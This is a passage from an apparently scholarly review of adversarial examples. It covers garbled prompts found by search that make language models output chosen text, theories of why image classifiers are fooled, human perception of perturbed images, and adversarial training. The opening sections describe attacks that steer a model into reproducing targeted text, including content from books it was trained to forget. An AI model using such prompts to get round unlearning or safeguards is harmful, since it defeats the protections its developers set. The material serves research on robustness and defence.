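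When the targets were strings of random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. It therefore works mainly by steering the model toward text it could plausibly have written anyway. Consistent with this, the search made a model produce facts from the Harry Potter books in 66% of cases, but in 36% after the model was trained to forget the books.

The prompts contain clues to the target sentence, but often not its words. On average, only about 2 of the 20 tokens came from the target, and prompts that shared more tokens with it were not significantly more successful. Many prompts for Wikipedia sentences contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although the targets never did. Prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". A prompt for a sentence about Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis included "wiki", "hen", "Road" and "Minnesota". Together these tokens indicate the kind of page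 and its subject, and the model can produce much of the rest from what it learned in training.

Models also rely on the recognizable pieces of a garbled prompt when it fails to produce its target answer. In one example from Nando Tezoh and colleagues, a string meant to produce "Roger Federer" contained "Federawre", and the model answered "Federer". Another string, meant to produce the names of the two sides in the First World War, began with the number 13, and the model answered "13th".

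Most of these prompts are fragile. Removing or replacing one random token made more than 70% of Cherepanova and Zou's successful prompts fail, and removing all the punctuation from the Llama prompts made 97% of them fail. This is compatible with Rakotonirina's finding that most prompts contain a useless token. If only about a fifth of the tokens are useless, a random deletion will usually hit one that matters.

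### Different activity inside the model

The best evidence for something like a private code comes from looking inside the models. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, studied two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to. They compared prompts written by people, strings found with AutoPrompt, and trained vectors that match no real tokens. On the larger model, the human prompts averaged 28.8% accuracy, the strings 46.1% and the vectors 58.0%.

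Kervadec and colleagues recorded which units became active for each prompt and measured the overlap between prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33 to 66, while prompts of different kinds overlapped by only 13 to 26, even when they asked for the same facts. The researchers suggest that the models had accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural language.

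They then looked for units that were typical of each kind of prompt and checked which words activated them in Wikipedia text. In OPT-350m, the units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "why", "noticed" and "really". Those typical of AutoPrompt's strings often responded to programming terms such as "handler" and "iterator". But only four units in each model met their criteria for AutoPrompt's strings, which is very little evidence for a pathway. In the larger model, these units also responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap between different kinds of prompts tended to be higher.

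A difference in activity doesn't show that the model processes the prompt's meaning through different units. A string full of symbols and broken words will activate units that respond to code, whether or not those units help produce the answer. One of the AutoPrompt strings puts "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" between a place and its continent. The word "Antarctica" alone may be enough to make the model answer with a continent. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the unusual units contribute to correct answers.

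Melamed and colleagues tested this more directly on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. At each layer, they found the features that best distinguished garbled prompts from their ordinary counterparts. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with high accuracy using a small number of these features. They then set the features to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. If garbled prompts depended on a separate pathway, predictions should have changed much more for them than for ordinary prompts. In most layers, the change was about equal for both, although the first and last layers of some models were exceptions.

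The group also compared the predictions that each layer would make if it were the last. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for a garbled prompt and its ordinary counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and became similar again in the last few. The final agreement is expected because the search selected garbled prompts that produced it. The divergence in the middle suggests that the model does not simply convert the garbled prompt into the ordinary one early on and then process it as usual.

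Models have ways of restoring damaged words. *Word Form Matters* (2025) studied words with scrambled letters and identified specific attention heads that process a word's form. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that determine which other tokens the model draws on. The models gave substantial attention to the pieces of scrambled words from the first layer onward. But a scrambled word still has all its letters, while many unreadable prompts contain only hints of the original text, so this mechanism can explain only part of their effect.

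### How much each reading explains

Language models can pick out ordinary words from unreadable strings made of real tokens. This explains most of what researchers have found about such strings, including the key tokens, the foreign synonyms and the poor results without the original words. The model usually needs only enough hints about the subject, the kind of document and the next word to make one continuation more likely than the others, and doesn't have to reconstruct a hidden sentence.

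This reading leaves some things unexplained. Rakotonirina and colleagues do not show why a prompt needs a filler token where hundreds of unrelated tokens would work. Cherepanova and Zou also found that successful garbled prompts could work better than a plain request to repeat the target sentence, which contains every word of it. For Wikipedia sentences on Llama-2-7B, a typical target token had a probability of about 55% after the garbled prompt and 15% after the request. This difference need not come from a code in the garbled prompts, since the search had tuned each one to raise exactly this probability, and the plain request did better on Vicuna. But the Llama result shows that a prompt's effect can depend on more than its recognizable words.

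The idea of a private code fits trained vectors better than it fits text. The vectors in Kervadec's study contained no words for the models to recover, yet they worked best. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) also found that trained vectors work differently from instructions and worked examples, in that they have little effect on the earlier layers and act mostly in the later ones. However, each set of vectors was trained for one task, and nothing in these results suggests that they have fixed meanings a model could combine into new messages, as it can with words.

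## Why models use patterns that people ignore

A reader who sees the output of an unreadable prompt can often identify the words that produced it, but the change to a perturbed photograph looks like static even when amplified. Researchers have several explanations for why such changes affect models. Some argue that the patterns really do help predict the class, and others that networks store too many features in too little space. Some point to shortcuts such as texture, and others to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

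### Patterns that are useful but easy to reverse

Training rewards a classifier for accuracy, so the classifier will use any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not people can see it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many perturbations work by changing accuracy-improving patterns that people can't see.

They define a feature f as any calculation that turns a picture x into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

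E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has added the worst perturbation r within the limit:

E[min over r of y · f(x + r)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse it.

A simplified version of the group's mathematical example shows why an accurate classifier would rely on such a feature. Suppose that a classifier measures the outline of an animal and a faint pattern in its fur. The outline measurement averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The fur measurement averages only 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, but its standard deviation is just 0.05. If both follow bell curves and vary independently, the most accurate classifier divides each average by the variance to get its weight:

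score = outline + 40 × fur

A positive score means "dog". Now let an attacker move each measurement by up to 0.2:

| Measurements used | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and fur | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| Outline only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The fur pattern predicts the class better on ordinary pictures because it varies so little within each class. But the attacker can change a dog's average from 0.1 to −0.1, and the classifier's large weight on the pattern magnifies the effect of that change. A classifier that did not use the pattern would be much harder to fool, but it would also be much less accurate on ordinary pictures.

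### Training on pictures that look mislabeled

Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea on real pictures as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and perturb it slightly until the classifier outputs a chosen wrong class, such as "cat".
3. Label the altered picture "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the altered pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

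If the perturbations were only quirks of the original classifier, the new network should learn nothing from them that helps it classify ordinary pictures. The group ran one version of the test with a random wrong class for each picture and another with a fixed rule that, for example, labeled every dog "cat". The fixed rule makes the test harder because a network that learned from what people see in those pictures would call real dogs cats.

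| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy, so the new network learned a great deal from pictures that a person would consider mislabeled.

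The same idea could explain transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network also fools others. Networks trained on similar pictures should pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses a feature for one network should reverse it for others. The group trained five network designs on the pictures altered by the fixed rule. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

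### The replies of 2019

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. Two of them, both skeptical at first, successfully repeated the relabeling experiment (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*), so the dispute was about what the result means.

The perturbations might have added faint traces of visible features. To test this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures using only ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy when the wrong classes were assigned at random, so robust features probably account for part of the original result in that version. It reached only 6.8%, below chance, when the wrong classes were assigned by a fixed rule. The original result for the fixed rule is therefore more convincing,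 even though its accuracy was lower than in the random version.

This kind of learning also works without perturbations. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, and kept its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these unaltered pictures classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled an "8". A network trained on these labeled pictures recognized 91% of real digits. He concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the new network partly copies that earlier network.

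Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that copying a network's features is what they had proposed, and that a copy could do well on ordinary pictures only if the copied features were useful there. The reply is fair, but Wallace's experiments show that learning from wrong labels is not specific to non-robust features.

The most important challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that do not behave like features. He trained ten extra networks of the same design as the target and searched for a perturbation r that minimizes

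loss(target network, x + r, wrong class) + average loss(other networks, x + r, correct class)

The search therefore looked for a change that fools one network and leaves the others unaffected. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 levels out of 255:

| Measure | Ordinary perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
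| Transfer to a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Retrained network gives the correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Retrained network gives the class assigned by the rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A new network trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations learned from the visible objects and applied the wrong labels it had been taught. The perturbations fooled the target network but gave the new one nothing useful to learn. Nakkiran calls them bugs, meaning flaws of one particular network.

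His results for ordinary perturbations also qualify the original claim. Even with these, the retrained network followed the visible object more often than the perturbation (40.4% against 23.7%) when he limited the change to each pixel value. When he limited the total change instead, it followed the perturbation more often (33.2% against 27.3%). How much a network relies on non-robust features over robust ones therefore depends on how the perturbations are made.

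Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise without non-robust features in the data. He generated all-black and all-white pictures with slight pixel noise and mislabeled 10% of them. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a sensible classifier could withstand changes of 0.9. But when a network was trained until it had memorized nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every picture. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

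Ilyas's group accepted that such bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They mainly argued that fixing bugs would not be enough as long as networks also learn useful features that are easy to reverse. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer.

### How many adversarial examples are bugs

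In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often an ordinary search finds perturbations that alter real features and how often it finds bugs. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also substantially changed these networks' average output, they took it to have altered a real feature, and if the output hardly changed, they counted it as a bug.

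The share of successful attacks that were bugs, meaning they used patterns specific to one network, depended on how large a perturbation was allowed. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the share was 39.6% with a limit of 3 levels, 14.5% with 5 levels and 0.2% with 8 levels. Bugs often need smaller changes, but when larger changes are allowed, the search almost always uses patterns that other networks share.

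Bugs were also more fragile. When the group slightly rotated, cropped or recolored pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. With perturbations that the group had built not to transfer, the network returned to the correct class in about 86% of cases.

Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 3 levels from 39.6% to 16.2%. It did not make the features harder to alter. The total change needed averaged 0.38 with and without the method, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. Bugs and easily altered features therefore seem to have different causes and may need different remedies. This measure is limited because it counts any weakness the five networks share as a feature, even one that comes from their common design.

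Crawford and colleagues also reexamined the other half of the 2019 evidence. Ilyas's group had rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and found that ordinary training on these pictures produced some resistance to attack. In the 2026 replication, a network trained this way kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks of 3 levels but only 2.0% at 8 levels, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. The network had apparently found non-robust features in the supposedly robust pictures. Removing such features from a dataset is evidently harder than it appeared in 2019.

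### Whether the patterns are informative

People might ignore non-robust features because human perception cannot pick them up, or because the features carry little information about what is in the picture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) leans toward the first explanation, with limits such as an inability to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, favor the second.

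Li's group reasoned that a truly informative feature should help a network however it learns. They took pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, again made with classifiers trained on labels, and trained networks on them without labels. These networks learned by filling in hidden parts of a picture, matching two altered versions of the same picture, or removing noise. The group then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy of natural pictures, whatever the training method. For non-robust features, the lowest share was 31%.

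Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But the features in their pictures came from networks trained on labels, so the test favored training with labels. Networks trained in other ways may have their own non-robust features, which would fit their finding that adversarial examples hardly transfer between training methods.

Non-robust features can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features that happen to point to the wrong class.

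### Superposition

Inside a network, a layer that outputs 512 numbers can represent 512 features, such as these patterns, each as a direction at right angles to all the others. It can represent many more if the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. This usually works because only a few features are active in any one picture.

A layer with two dimensions might represent two features, "cat" with the direction (1, 0) and "wheel" with the direction (0.1, 0.995). The network measures how much "cat" is present by multiplying each of the layer's numbers by the matching number in the cat direction and adding the results. A picture with a wheel and no cat gives a cat reading of 0.1. A threshold of, say, 0.5 would filter out this interference.

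With many features, the reading is

cat reading = cat activation + Σ (activation of feature i × its overlap with cat)

Suppose 200 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1 or −0.1, and a perturbation can raise or lower each one's activation by up to 0.05. Each change then shifts the "cat" activation by at most 0.005. An attacker who chooses every direction correctly raises it by 200 × 0.005 = 1.0, as much as a real cat would, while random changes typically shift it by about 0.07. Small effects add up in the same way as in the argument about linear classifiers, but here they come from features inside the network. This would also explain why the perturbation looks like noise, since it combines small changes to many unrelated features.

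In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, the overlap between features stored in the same numbers, makes networks easier to attack. They used small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. Such networks store more features, with more overlap, when features are rarely active. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were active and found that networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped temporarily when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

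Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they compared versions of the network ResNet18 that had different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In ResNet18's last stage, adversarial examples made with many small steps also activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for ordinary pictures. Both results fit the idea that superposition matters, but activations could become easier to rebuild for other reasons, such as being simpler overall.

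Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, built an artificial task in which they could calculate the best attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than there are classes. If Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions of the current and target classes, the best perturbation is proportional to

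Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. But the match is weak evidence about what causes the vulnerability, because the formula is also the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and a gradient-based attack on a linear network should follow that gradient whatever the cause.

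Two other tests are more informative. In the first, the group made the layer wide enough to give each class its own direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In the second, they varied which kinds of evidence tended to occur together in the training data. Without these correlations, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. With strong correlations, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

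The group then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how each attack affected classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with the effects they expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten numbers. The two-number network classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-number network, so the strongest correlation came from a badly restricted classifier. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79.

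Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Nakkiran's work with black and white pictures also suggests that it isn't necessary, because a network that has only two classes to separate can be easy to fool after memorizing wrong labels.

Elimadi (2026) connects this explanation with non-robust features in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* He trained small networks to reconstruct 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Networks trained adversarially dropped exactly the 70 faint features, which left them fewer features to store and less overlap between them. In some settings, networks trained ordinarily kept all 100. The result is suggestive, but the strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones, so dropping the faint ones added very little reconstruction error. The networks also did not classify anything, so none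 of the features could help predict a class.

### Texture and other shortcuts

People can see some of the patterns that classifiers overuse, such as texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and ImageNet-trained networks pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while the network ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time.

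The preference for texture over shape comes largely from the training pictures. Local texture is often enough to identify an object in ordinary photographs, so training on them does little to make a network learn the whole shape. Geirhos's group repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for telling classes apart. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

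Newer models behave more like people. In 2023, Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer, chose the shape 87% of the time. In 2025, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues published tests of models that combine vision and language. They could shift the share of shape answers to as low as 49% or as high as 72% by changing only the prompt, but none of the models reached the human figure. These tests predate the leading models of late 2026.

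In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues described texture bias as one case of shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. Non-robust features also fit this description. But texture bias alone cannot explain invisible perturbations, because elephant skin is visible to people, and changing the pixel values in a cat photo by a few levels does not add that texture. Even a network that relies mainly on shape may measure it in a way that a small perturbation can disturb.

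### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

Some researchers have tried to prove that adversarial examples must exist whatever a network learns. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a classifier must identify which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. In 500 dimensions, one network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. Yet an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

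The group proved that this follows from even a tiny error rate. For any classifier, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10. An error rate of one in 10 million gives 0.23. Making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate therefore little more than doubles the distance.

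Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A model's errors on the sphere stay farthest from other points if they form a single cap around a pole. But even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so most points are close to an error.

The proof applies only to classifiers that make errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network suited to the task on unlimited data, and it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that, after training on a modest amount of data, classifies almost every point correctly, even under attack. For this task, adversarial examples result from small errors, not from the spheres themselves.

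Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that does not depend on the error rate. Suppose a classifier assigns no more than half of a sphere with radius 1 to the class "cat". The other classes then cover at least half, and the share of the sphere within a distance ε of them is at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With 500 dimensions and ε = 0.2, this is more than 99.99%. Almost every point that the classifier calls a cat is therefore close to a point that it does not call a cat.

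The guarantee weakens if real cats are concentrated in a small part of the sphere, because they might all lie in the tiny safe region. In this example, the guarantee disappears once their peak density is about 34,000 times what it would be if they were spread evenly.

The same limitation applies to the group's result for pictures, a theorem about a cube like the one described earlier. If the total change can be as large as 10, the guarantee holds only for a class that fills at least about 10⁻¹³⁷ of the cube. But a class of pictures with 150,528 values that left 1% of each value's range unused would fill at most 10⁻⁶⁵⁷. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) concludes that concentrated classes can allow robust classifiers.

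Human vision also limits what such proofs can show about real pictures. A theorem that covers every classifier also covers people, since they sort pictures into classes. If people recognize nearly all photographs of cats, and no change of 8 levels makes them see another animal, then such photographs cannot meet the theorem's conditions for changes of that size. This is strong evidence rather than proof, because nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system to search for exceptions. It suggests that robust recognition of ordinary pictures is possible, but not that current training methods can achieve it.

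### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. Ordinary training favors any pattern that improves accuracy, including faint ones. A network with limited space may store these patterns in overlapping directions, and an attacker can then combine many small effects. Memorized labels or irregular boundaries also cause bugs. Crawford's measurements suggest that these bugs matter most for very small perturbations.

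Researchers disagree about where the weakness lies. Ilyas's group says a feature is non-robust because of how it appears in the pictures and how much an attacker may change them. Stevinson's group argues that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on how a network stores it. One way to test how much storage matters would be to reduce superposition in a full-sized classifier, using the same training pictures and no adversarial training. If the network remained just as easy to fool, the patterns in the data would be the better explanation.

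Learned features can't fully explain adversarial examples either. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist even for several kinds of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data. Several causes could also explain the high-dimensional regions that classifiers assign to each class, since these regions are the result of training and don't show how training produced them.

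Shortcut learning extends most easily to text. The trigger word "nobody" worked because models had learned a shortcut from their training data, much as image classifiers learn to rely on texture. A model that picks out keywords from an unreadable prompt also uses patterns that usually help with ordinary text. People can see these words, unlike most non-robust features.

Superposition probably occurs in language models too. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B represents each position in a text with 4,096 numbers but has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. This might help explain why some unreadable prompts need a filler token but still work when any of hundreds of unrelated tokens replaces it. However, the experiments on superposition described here used only artificial data and pictures. The proofs about spheres and cubes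 apply least well to language models, because they rely on small steps in any direction, which text does not allow.

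## How people respond to the same inputs, and training that narrows the gap

People are not entirely immune to adversarial examples, which seem strange partly because people assume they are. Since 2018, researchers have shown people pictures that fool networks and found that people respond to some of the patterns, but usually so weakly that it takes a carefully designed experiment to notice. Pictures made with adversarially trained networks are the exception, and can change what most people report seeing.

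### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each. That leaves the brain little time to use feedback from later stages of vision, so it should process a picture more like a network that handles it in one pass. People also make mistakes on unaltered pictures at this speed, which makes it easier to measure a small additional effect from altering them.

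Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, so the group relied on transfer from networks to people. They searched for perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, and added a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the human eye does, to keep the search from using details people can't see. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255. This is visible, but people with enough time still recognize the object.

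After each picture, the screen flashed high-contrast patterns to cut off further processing, and the person pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, the group turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which looks about equally noisy but no longer lines the pattern up with the object. On two networks that the search had not used, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

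Most people did worse with the proper perturbations:

| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the upside-down perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another test, neither answer was correct. A person might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people chose the targeted class more than half the time, so the perturbations carried some information about the target and did not only make the picture harder to see.

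The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and group sizes, and probably the same data. It estimates that the proper perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down ones. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the proper perturbations and 8.9% with the upside-down ones. Part of the effect may therefore come from perturbations that cover up useful parts of the animal.

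### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out which label a network gave to a strange picture. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of these, they told people that a machine had labeled the picture and asked them to guess the label. The first experiment used 48 of the evolved patterns that Nguyen's group had made to fool AlexNet. When people chose between AlexNet's label and a random one, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time.

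For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the data and calculated how often people agreed on average:

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
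| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 options | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Say what the picture is, from 48 options | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight pictures of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guess which digit the network saw in an altered digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Guess the label of a photograph with an altered corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
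| Guess the label of an altered 3D object | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two percentages differ most when people had 48 options. Someone who guesses at random on 48 pictures will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. By this rule, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched it on half or more of the pictures. The agreement is too consistent to be chance, but people still disagreed with the network about nine times out of ten.

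Agreement also varied greatly between pictures. A few looked like the object, such as one that AlexNet labeled "chainlink fence". For 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colors and simple shapes. One pattern that AlexNet labeled "volcano" contains a bright orange curve, so "volcano" is the obvious guess if the other options are random. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, which can also have a glowing orange curve. Across ten such pictures, people chose AlexNet's label 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were competing labels like these and 49.8% of the time when they were random, where chance was 25%.

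The researchers chose the competing labels by hand to make the task hard, so 28.5% does not measure agreement in general. But the orange curve only narrowed the options for people, while it was enough for AlexNet to choose one class with more than 99% confidence, even though the same competing labels were among its 1,000 classes.

People's answers also depend on how the pictures were made. The evolved static in Zhou and Firestone's experiment often has a faint object near the middle, which people may notice if they look closely. Dujmović and colleagues made new static with a gradient-based search and asked people which of three pictures matched a label. People did no better than chance, overall or on any single picture.

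The group also collected 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. People chose that label less often than chance when the other options shared its colors and shapes. So a pattern that has the same effect on many networks does not necessarily have that effect on people.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks' confident labels may mean less than they seem to, because a classifier can only divide its probability among the available labels, while a person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda photograph, and suggest that the limits of eyes and screens explain this better than any difference between how people and networks recognize objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that many attacks change things people can easily see, such as an object's color or pose, so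 the limits of eyesight can't be the main explanation.

### Small changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller perturbations and let people look as long as they liked. In three experiments, each with almost 400 people, the researchers showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a particular thing, such as a cat. The largest change to any pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels.

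In one experiment, the group made two versions of a picture of, for example, a cat, one perturbed toward "cat" and the other away from it. People chose the version perturbed toward the class about 54% of the time, averaged over all classes and perturbation sizes. They might have preferred it merely because one perturbation sharpened the picture and the other blurred it. In another experiment, the group added a perturbation toward "cat" to one copy of a picture of something else, and the mirror image of that perturbation to another copy. People chose the copy with the unmirrored perturbation about 56% of the time, but that copy also looked slightly more distorted.

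The third experiment avoids both problems. The group took a photograph of, say, an omelet and perturbed one copy toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". They sometimes asked people which copy looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's choices depended on the question, whereas a preference for the sharper or more distorted copy would have led them to pick the same one both times. About 56% of the time, they picked the copy that the networks would have picked.

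With perturbations of only 2 levels, people still agreed with the networks on 52% of trials. A network that was not used in the search agreed on 85.3%. If both chose at random whenever they did not follow the perturbation, these rates would mean that people followed it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

These results show that people are sensitive to the perturbations, but nobody in the experiments mistook an omelet for a cat. They had to choose between two pictures that looked almost the same, and neither answer was wrong. When people sorted single altered pictures into classes, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels. Elsayed's experiment came closer to fooling people, because some pressed "cat" for a picture of a dog, but they had barely seen it. By contrast, an attack on a network makes it output the wrong class with high confidence, however long it has to process the picture.

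Searches that used transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture to each other, produced perturbations that follow the edges of objects more closely than searches that used convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighborhoods. When people had to choose which picture was the better example of the target class, they picked the transformer's about 61% of the time. The transformer also relied slightly more on shape than the convolutional network did.

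### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defense, uses the attack as part of the training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss low on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues instead look for weights that make the loss low after an attacker has done as much damage as the limit allows:

min over θ of E[ max over r of loss(θ, x + r, y) ]

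As before, x is a picture, y is its correct label and r is a perturbation of size at most ε. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

Suppose one set of weights has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 4.0 under attack, while another has 0.4 and 1.0. Ordinary training selects the first set because its loss on ordinary pictures is lower, while adversarial training minimizes the loss under attack and so selects the second.

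The training program alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a batch of labeled training pictures.
2. Attack each picture with projected gradient descent. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps.
3. Keep the correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

In the third step, the program treats the perturbation as fixed. By Danskin's theorem, this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but in the experiments the loss under attack fell steadily.

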